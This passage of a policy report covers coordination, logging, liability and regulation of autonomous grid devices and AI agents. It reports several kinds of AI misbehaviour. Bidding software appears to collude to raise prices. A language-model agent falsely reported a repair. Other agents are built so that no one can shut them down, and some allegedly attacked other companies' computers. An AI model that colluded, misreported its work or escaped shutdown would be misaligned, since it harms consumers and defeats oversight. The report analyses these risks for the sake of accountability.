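Field evidence comes from large grid batteries in Australia. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, linked 42 batteries to the companies that supplied their bidding software and examined their five-minute bids from April 2025 to February 2026. Batteries with the same supplier tended to change their bids together. That alone does not show collusion, since shared software may use the same forecasts.

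Eschenbaum recalculated market outcomes with lower bids from individual batteries and found that, in the evening peak, batteries often passed up sales that would have earned their owners money but reduced the profits of rivals with the same software. The bids fitted a model in which the software weighted those rivals' profits almost as heavily as the owner's. None of 500 comparison groups of batteries from other suppliers explained the bids as well.

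The effect appeared only where one supplier handled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. Eschenbaum estimates that it cost consumers about $5.5 million a year. The evidence comes from bids, not from the software's code, and it does not show that the software learned this behaviour. A shared optimiser with the wrong objective could have the same effect.

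More public information may make coordination easier. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model agents, notes that high prices among learning programs depend partly on what the programs can observe. In July 2025, Australia began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. Eschenbaum found that batteries with the same software then acted more alike, but also became better at saving energy for times of shortage.

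Neither study covers home batteries, whose owners rarely bid in a market themselves. But an aggregator with 1 GW of them could affect prices, and several aggregators might buy the same bidding software.

### Ways to keep devices apart

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay | A sudden step when many devices start together | It does not reduce the total and is unsuitable for urgent actions |
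| Varied settings | A whole fleet switching off at one frequency or voltage | Some owners' devices switch off more often than others' |
| Staged updates | A faulty update stopping the whole fleet | Security repairs take longer |
| Fleet-wide limits | One company moving more power than the grid can absorb | Several fleets can still act together |
| Testing before connection | Wrong settings and known faults | A test of one device does not show how thousands interact |

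In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require an electric car charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. The rules took effect on 30 June 2022, according to the official guidance, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022).

If 200,000 chargers each start drawing 7 kW, spreading the starts over ten minutes limits the rise in demand to 2.3 MW per second. The chargers must also support a delay of up to 30 minutes, which would reduce the rate to 0.8 MW per second. The maximum delay must be remotely adjustable, but the rule on delays does not specify who may change it. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply when the charger is responding to a signal to help balance the grid. Without that exception, a device paid to respond within a second might wait ten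 minutes.

The same rule would suit home batteries that charge on a tariff and most irrigation pumps. On average, it makes the owner wait five minutes. Refrigeration units could wait briefly before restarting after a power cut, but a vaccine refrigerator that has already warmed to 7.4 °C should start at once.

Giving devices different settings works for faults that a delay would make worse, as in Germany. But an inverter that switches off at 50.25 Hz will lose more solar power over the years than one that switches off at 51.00 Hz. Reducing output gradually treats owners more equally and is better wherever the hardware allows it.

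A manufacturer that updates 5 per cent of its batteries a day needs 20 days to reach all 200,000, but a fault that stops the first group removes only 50 MW instead of 1 GW. For an urgent security repair, updating larger groups may be worth the risk. Updating in stages only reveals faults that appear quickly. No staged introduction would have exposed the problem with Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, because the grid frequency rarely rose that high.

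A fleet-wide limit could prevent an aggregator from changing its total output by more than, say, 100 MW a minute. The aggregator's server should enforce the limit, and the batteries themselves should change their output gradually, so that one faulty server cannot breach it. Somebody also has to add up the fleets, because five companies with 600 MW each might each comply with a 1 GW limit and still move 3 GW in total when the price changes.

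Before a device is connected, tests should simulate many copies of it running alongside other manufacturers' devices, at unusual frequencies and voltages and after a lost connection. Learned controllers need retesting when the mix of devices around them changes, because they may adapt to one another. Installers' work also needs checking. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended that grid operators verify protection settings and that small solar systems be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

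### Who can change thousands of devices, and who pays

No single owner in Germany could have solved the 50.2 Hz problem, and few had a reason to try. Under the ordinance, transmission operators decided which solution each inverter needed and published it in a list, as *System Stability Regulation* describes. Local network operators hired the electricians. Owners had to provide information and allow access, but could propose another date. According to Döring, an owner who refused to cooperate could lose the subsidised price for solar power.

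Owners of the solar systems did not have to pay for the change. Local network operators could recover half the cost through network charges, and the renewable energy levy on electricity bills covered the rest. This was fair, because the owners had followed the rules in force when they installed their systems, and everyone on the grid benefited.

Owners of the larger plants in the 49.5 Hz programme had to arrange the work themselves and risked a fine if they didn't. They paid the first €7.50 per kilowatt of capacity and a quarter of anything above that. For a 1,000 kW plant with a bill of €15,500, the owner paid €9,500, which was the first €7,500 plus a quarter of the remaining €8,000.

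Britain first offered money and then enforced a deadline to get protection settings changed on small generators. The protection disconnects a generator when the local network loses its link to the main grid, but sensitive settings could also disconnect generators during disturbances elsewhere. Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* explains that existing generators had to adopt the settings required of new ones, and that owners could apply for funding. After two rounds of applications, the programme had approved £11 million for 6,457 MW of generation, according to National Grid ESO, which expected savings of £10 million a year in operating costs. The deadline for generators between 11 kW and 50 MW was 1 September 2022. Funding has closed, but owners who have not complied may still face enforcement, according to SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of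 Mains Change Programme*.

The British payments come to about £1,700 per megawatt, while the German solar estimate works out at €7,000 to €19,000. Much of the difference probably comes from size. The average British application covered 2 MW and the average German solar system was under 30 kW, so Germany needed far more visits per megawatt.

Visiting 200,000 home batteries would cost €40 million to €110 million at the German cost per system. A manufacturer could now change most of them remotely in a day at little cost, but a wrong setting would spread just as fast. A regulator should authorise changes to settings that protect the grid after the grid operator has tested them. The manufacturer should then introduce the changes in stages and tell the owners. The manufacturer should pay if it departed from the rules, but if the rules were wrong, the cost should be recovered through network charges,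 as in Germany.

Owners also deserve compensation when a change permanently reduces what their device can do. If a regulator cut each battery's maximum export from 5 kW to 4 kW to limit the fleet to 800 MW, a household paid A$1 per kilowatt-hour could lose A$1 for every hour of full export. Across 200,000 households, the combined loss could reach A$200,000 an hour, which the regulator should compare with the cost of holding more reserve power.

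## Records, liability and regulation

Investigators of the Iberian blackout could not establish why most of the plants in the final group disconnected. Without a known cause, it is hard to decide who should pay or what to change. An autonomous device often acts with nobody watching, so an inquiry depends mainly on what the device recorded.

### What a device should record

| Record | What it should contain | Example for a home battery |
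|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Raw values, before any filtering | Grid frequency, charge level, cell temperature |
| Software version | The program, its settings and any model or prompt | Version 4.1, with a dead band of 0.15 Hz |
| Operating envelope | The limits in force, and who set each one | The network operator's export limit of 1.5 kW |
| Instruction and source | The command and the credential behind it | "Discharge at 5 kW", from the aggregator |
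| Action | What the controller ordered and what a meter measured | Ordered 1.5 kW, measured 1.48 kW |
| Override | Who intervened, when and for how long | The owner stopped exports for two hours |
| Clock | The time, a running number and every correction | Record 20,417, clock put back by one second |

These records let an engineer replay a decision made by a fixed rule or a trained model, if the maker has kept the exact version of that rule or model. A replay is less reliable for a language-model agent, so its log also needs the full prompt, the output and every tool call. The agent's own summary is poor evidence, as the false report of a repaired television plug showed.

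A version number can also be wrong. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. It proposes computing a fingerprint from the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with what that model should do. The scheme is for software agents such as trading bots, but a battery that reports version 4.1 while running 4.2 would mislead an inquiry in the same way.

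### Keeping the log honest

A device can make its log tamper-evident by linking the records. For each new record rₙ it computes

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where hₙ₋₁ is the previous result. If someone later alters record 500, its result changes, and so does every result after it. But a person who controls the device could recalculate the whole chain. The device should therefore regularly send its latest result, which takes only 32 bytes, to someone with a different interest, such as the owner of the cargo.

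In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) use linked records for a proposed public register of AI systems, so that anyone who holds an earlier signed copy of the result can detect a change, even one made by the registrar. They acknowledge that outside tests cannot show whether a register publishes everything it holds. Device logs have the same weakness. Numbering records in sequence reveals a deletion, but the chain cannot reveal an event that the device never recorded or a reading that was false from the start.

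At 64 bytes a minute, a device fills a 4 MB memory in 43 days. A battery that stores ten 8-byte frequency readings a second would fill it in 14 hours. The battery could instead store one-minute averages and keep the fast readings only for the minute before and the minute after a disturbance, which takes about 10 kilobytes per disturbance. Records of instructions, overrides and software changes are rare and small, so the device should keep them until another computer has a copy.

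A container that is out of contact for 21 days needs less than 2 MB to store a record every minute. Tampering is a greater problem than storage, because the container cannot send its latest result to anyone and somebody on board could rewrite three weeks of records. The cargo owner can guard against this by placing a separate temperature logger among the boxes.

The quartz clock described earlier would be off by about 36 seconds after those 21 days, which hardly matters for cargo. Timing matters more on the grid, where a battery that sets its clock once a day can be off by almost two seconds. In the Iberian blackout, whole groups of plants disconnected within that time. Equipment that reacts to the grid needs a clock accurate to a fraction of a second so that an inquiry can put events in order.

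To protect a household's privacy, a home battery can keep its full log in the house and send out only 32-byte fingerprints computed from it. If the battery chains a fingerprint of each record instead of the record itself, the household can later reveal the records from the hour of an accident and keep the rest private. The battery must add a random number to each record before computing its fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could test every possible power reading until one matched.

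But the household can also delete the log. The missing records would be obvious, but their contents would be lost, which would be unfair to a neighbour whose house caught fire. Records from the minutes around a safety fault should therefore go automatically to someone the household and the maker both trust.

### One spoiled shipment

Suppose the health ministry's vaccine arrives in the leased container from the first section. The vaccine had to stay between 2 and 8 °C, but the ministry's own logger shows more than eight hours above 8 °C on the twelfth night. There are four possible explanations.

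| Explanation | Controller's temperature reading | Setting in force | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Steady at 5 °C | 5 °C | The ministry's logger disagrees with the controller's sensor |
| Bad setpoint | Rises to 13 °C | 13 °C | An authorised person chose that value for this container |
| Late override | Rises | 5 °C | The compressor stopped, and help came long after the alarm |
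| Wrong command | Rises to 13 °C | 13 °C | The sender meant the command for another container |

A bad setpoint and a wrong command look identical in the temperature record of a refrigerated shipment. Only the source of the instruction distinguishes them. Investigators also need the booking form to check what temperature the cargo required, since 13 °C is a sensible setting for bananas.

Suppose the records give this sequence:

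| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:55 | The carrier's fleet software tells the container to hold 13 °C, and the controller accepts |
| 02:10 | The satellite link fails |
| 02:40 | The air passes 8 °C |
| 02:45 | The controller raises an alarm, but cannot send it |
| 09:30 | The link returns and the alarm reaches an engineer |
| 10:05 | The engineer restores the setting to 5 °C |
| 11:00 | The air falls below 8 °C |

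The fleet software's log shows that a manager had selected a container of bananas, but an update two days earlier had introduced an error in the container numbers. The cause was therefore a wrong command from faulty software, and the record of software versions suggests that the supplier was responsible.

If the vaccine can tolerate only four hours above 8 °C, it had spoiled by 06:40, almost three hours before anyone received the alarm, so the 35 minutes the engineer took to respond made no difference. A siren on the container might have saved it. An operating envelope of 2 to 8 °C, set at loading, would also have saved it, because the controller would have rejected the command. The shipping line left the maker's much wider limits in place, so it probably bears part of the blame.

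### Who may have to pay

| Party | Common ground for a claim | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Poor maintenance, or ignoring a recall | Alarms and installed updates |
| Operator | Careless settings or supervision, or breach of contract | Instructions and response times |
| Aggregator | Commands beyond what the customer agreed to | Commands and the operating envelope |
| Maker | A defective product or a harmful update | Sensor readings and software version |
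| Software supplier | Defective software, or breach of contract | Software version, inputs and outputs |

In the example, the carrier's contract may cap its liability at $50,000, although the vaccine was worth $1 million. The ministry would have to seek the other $950,000 from someone else, most likely the software supplier, and would normally have to prove carelessness.

In negligence law, a company must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact way it came about. Blycha and colleagues therefore reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what a learned controller or an AI agent did. A shipping line, for example, can know that a mistaken remote command may spoil cargo without foreseeing the specific error in container numbers. The argument is convincing, but the claimant still has to show which precaution the company failed to take. Blycha and colleagues write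 that it is still an open legal question whether those who deploy AI agents should be liable without any proof of carelessness.

Under European law, liability for defective products already doesn't require proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Art of Service's *EU Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853)* explains that the old rules still govern products that reached the market before that date. A home battery sold in November 2026 could therefore remain under the old rules for as long as it is used, unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

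A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test takes account of other products likely to be connected to it, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A battery maker must therefore consider how its product behaves with a common inverter.

Developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. So a volunteer who publishes a free add-on for Home Assistant would not be liable under the directive if a language model used it to switch off a refrigerator.

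Makers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless software under their control caused it. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* explains that control includes the ability to supply updates. A battery maker that keeps the ability to update its product is therefore liable for a harmful update, and for failing to supply one needed for safety. This gives makers a reason to test updates properly, or to give up powers they don't need.

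Only people, not companies or ministries, can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property that they use only for work. If a battery burns down a kitchen, the family can claim for the kitchen but has to rely on the sales contract for the battery itself. Under the directive, the health ministry cannot claim for its vaccine, and a farmer whose pump floods a field of wheat cannot claim for the damage.

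Claimants can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. But the company only has to disclose evidence it already has, so a company that keeps few records has little to disclose. National law still governs negligence claims, because the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### What agency law offers

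Agency law covers situations where one person, the agent, makes legal commitments for another, the principal. The agent has actual authority if the principal granted it, expressly or by implication. An agent without actual authority may still have apparent authority if the principal led someone else to believe the agent was authorised and that person reasonably relied on that belief.

A device cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. It has no money to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned. Courts instead attribute its actions to whoever uses it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Blycha and colleagues note that in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading algorithm's deals were binding although no human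 had foreseen them.

Apparent authority matters most after revocation. Suppose a household's AI agent has sold power to an aggregator every evening for a year. The household then revokes the agent's authority without telling the aggregator, and the agent agrees to another sale later that day. If a court treated the AI agent like a human agent, the household would probably have to honour the deal.

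The same rule is also relevant to the battery owner who lay unconscious in hospital. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity ended the authority he had given, but he still had to pay a trader who did not know he had become insane. The owner's contract with the aggregator would normally continue, because losing capacity does not cancel an existing contract. Someone else could change the battery's settings on her behalf only if she had signed a lasting power of attorney before she lost capacity.

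Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An operator would register each AI system under the name of a legal person and attach contracts to it, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. A separate program, the legal interlock, would check each legally significant act against the contracts beforehand, then allow it, block it or refer it to a human. The other party's interlock would run its own check.

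If the household revoked its agent's authority, the system would send a message to the aggregator's interlock, which would block the 14:00 sale. The contract could also make this message count as legal notice, so that the agent's apparent authority ends too. If the aggregator missed the message, it could rely on the agent's credential only until the credential expired.

If a device is acting when its authority ends, the system would record both when the authority legally ended and when the device stopped. For the irrigation pump in the section on revocation, those times were 14:00 and 18:00, and 100 cubic metres of water were pumped in between. The document that ends the authority would settle the legal position of earlier acts and of anything attempted afterwards. That is better than leaving a court to decide whether a run that began lawfully at noon became wrongful at 14:00.

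Revoking a physical device's authority would trigger a hardware stop as soon as the device received the revocation. A device out of contact would lose its authority when a time limit set in its contracts expired. If stopping the device would cause damage, as with the vaccine container, the contracts could narrow its authority instead of ending it.

No results support the proposal yet. A simulation is running on a supercomputer, and Blycha and colleagues describe the expected benefits as design claims. They cite a test of ten language models in which external rules narrowed the spread in refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. That supports keeping the check separate from the model, but the test involved answers to written questions, not machines. The contracts can also contain badly drafted clauses, which an interlock will enforce just as reliably.

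### People who have signed nothing

The main objection to relying on contracts is that a device can harm people who never agreed to one. Suppose an aggregator's batteries overload the street transformer described earlier, and the 20 homes without batteries each lose A$300 worth of frozen food. The aggregator and its customers may have agreed which of them bears each loss, but their contracts give the neighbours no claim. Each neighbour would have to prove negligence, which would cost far more than A$300.

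Blycha and colleagues accept this limit. They think the most important legal question their proposal leaves open is how such contracts interact with negligence and other general law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, has also left this question open for cases with several AI agents.

Registration could still help strangers by identifying someone to sue. The proposed public record contains no names, so a neighbour would need the device's identifier and the registrar would have to disclose who is responsible for it. Ramil and colleagues also propose linking an agent's actions to a human by signature, so that the owner could not later deny responsibility, and committing collateral in advance.

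Collateral or compulsory insurance is probably the most practical remedy for small losses. Charging A$5 a year for each of 200,000 batteries would raise A$1 million a year, enough to pay for more than 160 incidents like the one on that street. But compensation would reach villagers only after their shallow wells had run dry, so they still need legal limits on pumping.

### Devices whose keys nobody controls

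All these remedies assume that some person or company is responsible for the device. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, examine AI agents that no single party can switch off. Such an agent keeps its private keys inside a sealed part of a processor, which even the computer's owner cannot read. It pays for its own computing with cryptocurrency and runs on machines with many unrelated owners. On one platform, Spore.fun, the developers cannot stop the agents after launch or obtain their keys.

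Responsibility is hard to assign because each party has a plausible excuse. The internet provider only carries data, the computer's owner cannot see what is running on it, and the chip maker designed the sealed area to keep everyone out. A court could order any of them to stop the agent, but it may be that none of them can.

Hu and Rong treat this as a matter of degree. For example, Truth Terminal, an agent that attracted a $50,000 investment in Bitcoin, depended on an account that a social media company could have closed. They suggest looking for similar points of leverage, such as an agent's funding and computing power, and building in limits before launch. They add that the many operators of a network could act together.

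All their examples are software. A physical device such as a pump is easier to stop, because somebody owns the land under it and can cut its power, but stopping a large number of devices is difficult. Some networks already reward people in cryptocurrency for contributing hardware such as solar panels. If 200,000 households let their batteries, with a combined power of one gigawatt, take commands from a program that nobody could change, any household could unplug its own battery, but no single order would stop them all.

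Blycha and colleagues would refuse to register an agent that acts only for itself. An agent that lost its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired. For equipment on the grid, it would be simpler to require a responsible person as a condition of connection, as South Australia does by requiring every covered solar system to have a relevant agent. The person who hosts a device and profits from it should be liable by default, because that person can at least disconnect it.

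### What current law settles

| Law | Main duties apply | Authorisation | Benefit | Override | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Partly, by keeping intruders out | No | Partly, since users can decline automatic updates | Partly, since users can erase settings |
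| EU Data Act | 12 September 2025 | For data, not commands | No | No | Partly, since recipients must erase data they no longer need |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No | No | Yes, through emergency stops | No |
| British licensing plans | Not yet in force | Partly, by deciding which companies may control loads | Partly, through consumer protection | Depends on the licence terms | Partly, if a company loses its licence |
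| United States | No single law | Mostly contract and state law | Mostly contract | Programme rules | Mostly contract |

None of these laws requires a device to have a stated beneficiary. Some narrower rules come closer, such as Germany's section 14a, which guarantees certain devices a minimum amount of power.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply to few of the devices described here. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It would not have covered Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, although that rule endangered the whole European grid.

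For learned controllers and language-model agents, the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. *Recital 55* of the Act describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

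The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July. The definition now excludes AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that lowers a utility's pumping pressure to save energy may not be exempt if its failure could leave a hospital without water. A model that schedules one home battery for profit is clearly exempt, but one that controls a gigawatt of home batteries may not be. The regulation gives no threshold for the size of a fleet.

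The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets a maker keep selling an existing model without meeting those duties, as long as at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design does not change significantly. This spares makers from recertifying old products but rewards them for leaving old designs unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some water utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

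Where the duties apply, a person must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and stop the system in a safe state. The system must log events automatically, and the companies involved must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act applies to providers outside Europe that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But requiring that a person can stop the system does not determine who may do so, or whether an aggregator still has a household's permission.

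#### Machinery, security and data

The Machinery Regulation covers most pumps and commercial refrigeration units, but not home batteries, which have no moving parts. It requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software. The log of these changes must cover five years, and records of decisions by safety software must cover one year. These rules come closest to requiring the records listed above. But the logs exist to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them, so the health ministry could not demand them simply because it owned spoiled cargo.

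The July 2026 amendment also moved AI in machinery from the AI Act to this regulation. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements, including human oversight and logs, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all products with software that can connect to a network. Makers must normally repair security flaws for at least five years, and since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Products must install security updates automatically by default, but users can decline them. Products must also let users erase all data and settings, which would help the couple who sold a house full of connected devices. But erasing a battery's data does not remove the battery from a utility's list. The Act also lets users opt out of security logging, which protects privacy but may leave an inquiry without logs to examine.

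Unlike the EU's inverter restrictions, the Cyber Resilience Act mainly regulates the product itself rather than where it comes from. It protects against intruders and careless makers but does not stop a maker with a valid signing key from changing what a battery does.

The Data Act lets the user of a connected product access its data and pass them to another company. A household could send its battery's records to a rival aggregator, or to an engineer checking the maker's account of a fault. The user is whoever owns the product or has a contractual right to use it. In the vaccine case that includes the shipping line but not the ministry, which owns only the cargo. The right covers data but not control, so a rival aggregator could see the battery's charge level but could not insist on sending it commands.

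#### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Energy Act 2023 allows the government to require licences for companies that control customers' electricity use remotely. The plans concentrate on households and small businesses, so they would cover an aggregator with home batteries but probably not a shipping line or a large pumping station. Licensing would determine which companies may do this work, a question the European laws leave open. A regulator could also withdraw a company's licence after serious misconduct.

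Losing its licence would stop a company from controlling any customer's battery, which is far too severe a penalty for a dispute with one household. The licence conditions should therefore require a company to stop controlling a customer's battery within a fixed time after the customer leaves, and to confirm that it has done so. A separate cybersecurity bill from November 2025 covers companies that control 300 MW or more, equivalent to about 60,000 home batteries at 5 kW each.

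The United States has no equivalent general law. Federal law recognises contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound, but it doesn't specify when that condition is met. Since 2020, federal energy rules have required regional grid operators to admit groups of small devices to their wholesale markets. These rules cover an aggregator's access to the market but don't determine its authority over a particular battery. The December 2025 guidance on human oversight is voluntary.

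Liability for defective products is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In the near future, lawsuits may settle more of these questions than legislation. Blycha and colleagues point to California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which will test whether a developer had adequate safeguards before its agents allegedly attacked other companies' computers. The case concerns software, but a ruling on what counts as adequate could influence later claims over batteries and pumps that run on similar models.
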